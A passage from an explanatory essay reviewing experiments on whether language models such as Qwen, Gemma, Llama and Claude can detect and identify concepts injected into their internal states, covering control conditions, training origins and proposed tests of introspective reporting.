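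Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On their account, a model names the right concept because the injection is still pushing it to talk about that concept, rather than because it has recognised the thought. The timing of the answers supports this account. The wrong guess "apple" came about 12 words into a reply, while correct answers came later, after about 43 words in one condition. For injections at the later layers, stopping the injection when the model began to answer made it mention the concept much less but barely changed how often it reported a detection.

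At the earlier layers, however, including the one where Qwen detected injections best, stopping the injection made no clear difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. So some trace of the concept must have lasted into the answer. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge other evidence of such traces but argue that a trace can influence what a model writes without the model recognising it.

The 53.9% probably overstates how often Qwen detected an injected thought. At many layers, it answered "yes" just as often when asked whether someone had injected a thought into a different model. The best layer did better on this control, but at one injection strength there, Qwen answered in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often to the real question, so a general tendency to agree can't explain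 all of its detections. It also gave no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 30 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

Detecting an internal change without being able to identify it is a smaller achievement than Lindsey's successes suggest, but it is still a limited form of self-knowledge. Similarly, a driver who hears an odd noise from the engine knows something about the car even if she can't name the faulty part. If she confidently blames the fan belt every time, we should still believe that she heard a noise, but disregard her diagnosis. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar comparison with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior.

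### An obsession in the prompt

Even a model that reports "something is unusual" may have detected a change in its internal processing, or only that the whole situation is odd. Lindsey's trials can't distinguish these possibilities, because the situation was odd only when there was an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but filled the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with X", where X was a concept.

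When the only options were an injected thought or no injected thought, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 10.9% of trials that had one and on 48.5% of gaslight trials. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also incorrectly reported injections on many gaslight trials. However, the prompt in those trials was plainly an attempt to plant a thought, and "injected thought" was the only option that reflected this.

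Singh and colleagues then offered prompt manipulation as a third answer, but models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B labeled 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation. When it reported either kind of interference, it did answer "injection" more often on real injections (52%) than on gaslight trials (38%), but this difference may not mean much because the results varied a lot from concept to concept.

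The test may also have been unusually hard. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B detected injections best at layer 2 of about 80, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. At layer 2, a model has hardly begun to process the words, so an injected concept may look much like another word in the prompt. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

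Confusion about the source would not rule out self-monitoring either. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them, just as people can feel anxious without knowing whether the cause is an exam or too much coffee. Their result removes a reason to believe in self-monitoring, because a general sensitivity to odd situations would produce the same answers.

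### Where the ability comes from

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the source of this ability in open models, including Gemma 3. The models detected injections at modest rates, with no false alarms, across different prompt wordings. Base models, trained only to predict text, couldn't do it. Macar and colleagues traced the ability to a later stage of training, in which a model learns to prefer better answers to worse ones, and found it strongest when the model was answering in its trained assistant role.

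This counts against the idea that models detect injections by imitating what people write about their own minds, since base models have learned from the same kind of writing. Later training could have helped either by making the models more sensitive to changes in their states or by teaching them to answer "no" unless something overrides that answer. Lindsey's base models often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected, which a habit of saying "no" would have prevented.

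Models may also detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials on which a model denied detecting an injection, and used its hidden states to estimate the answer it would have given had it stopped at each layer. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection, but later layers lowered them again. Macar and colleagues likewise think that models can do more than ordinary prompts bring out. They cite Rivera and Africa, whose fine-tuned model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it hadn't been trained on. A model can therefore learn to report the content of an injection, although the training may have created that ability rather than revealed it.

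### From a planted concept to a skill

Even a model that noticed and named every concept researchers injected would still be reporting something that didn't belong in its processing. When GPT-4 works on the triangle question, its knowledge of triangles should be active, so a detector of unusual states would have nothing to detect. Lindsey also warns that injection creates an unnatural situation, unlike any in a model's training or ordinary use.

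Reporting a concept is also different from reporting a method. If a model could look inward while solving the triangle question and correctly report "triangles", it would be reporting only the topic. To correctly describe how it adds, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have to report the two paths it uses.

Li and colleagues use that case as an example of what neurofeedback could one day test. Researchers could label sums by whether Haiku's internal estimate of "about 92" was active, then see whether Haiku could learn to predict the labels. But the estimate is active when the numbers add up to about 92, so anyone who noticed this could predict the labels by adding the numbers. Most labels for skills would have the same flaw, because the question largely determines which skill a model uses.

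A better test would keep the question the same and change how the model solves it. For example, researchers could suppress one of Haiku's two paths and, before it writes any steps, ask how it got its answer. If its description changed to match, and a second model couldn't detect the change from the same text, the description would depend on the process it described. The model might still be reacting to the interference, as it may be when it detects an injected concept. Researchers would also need problems that a model solves in different ways on different attempts without interference.
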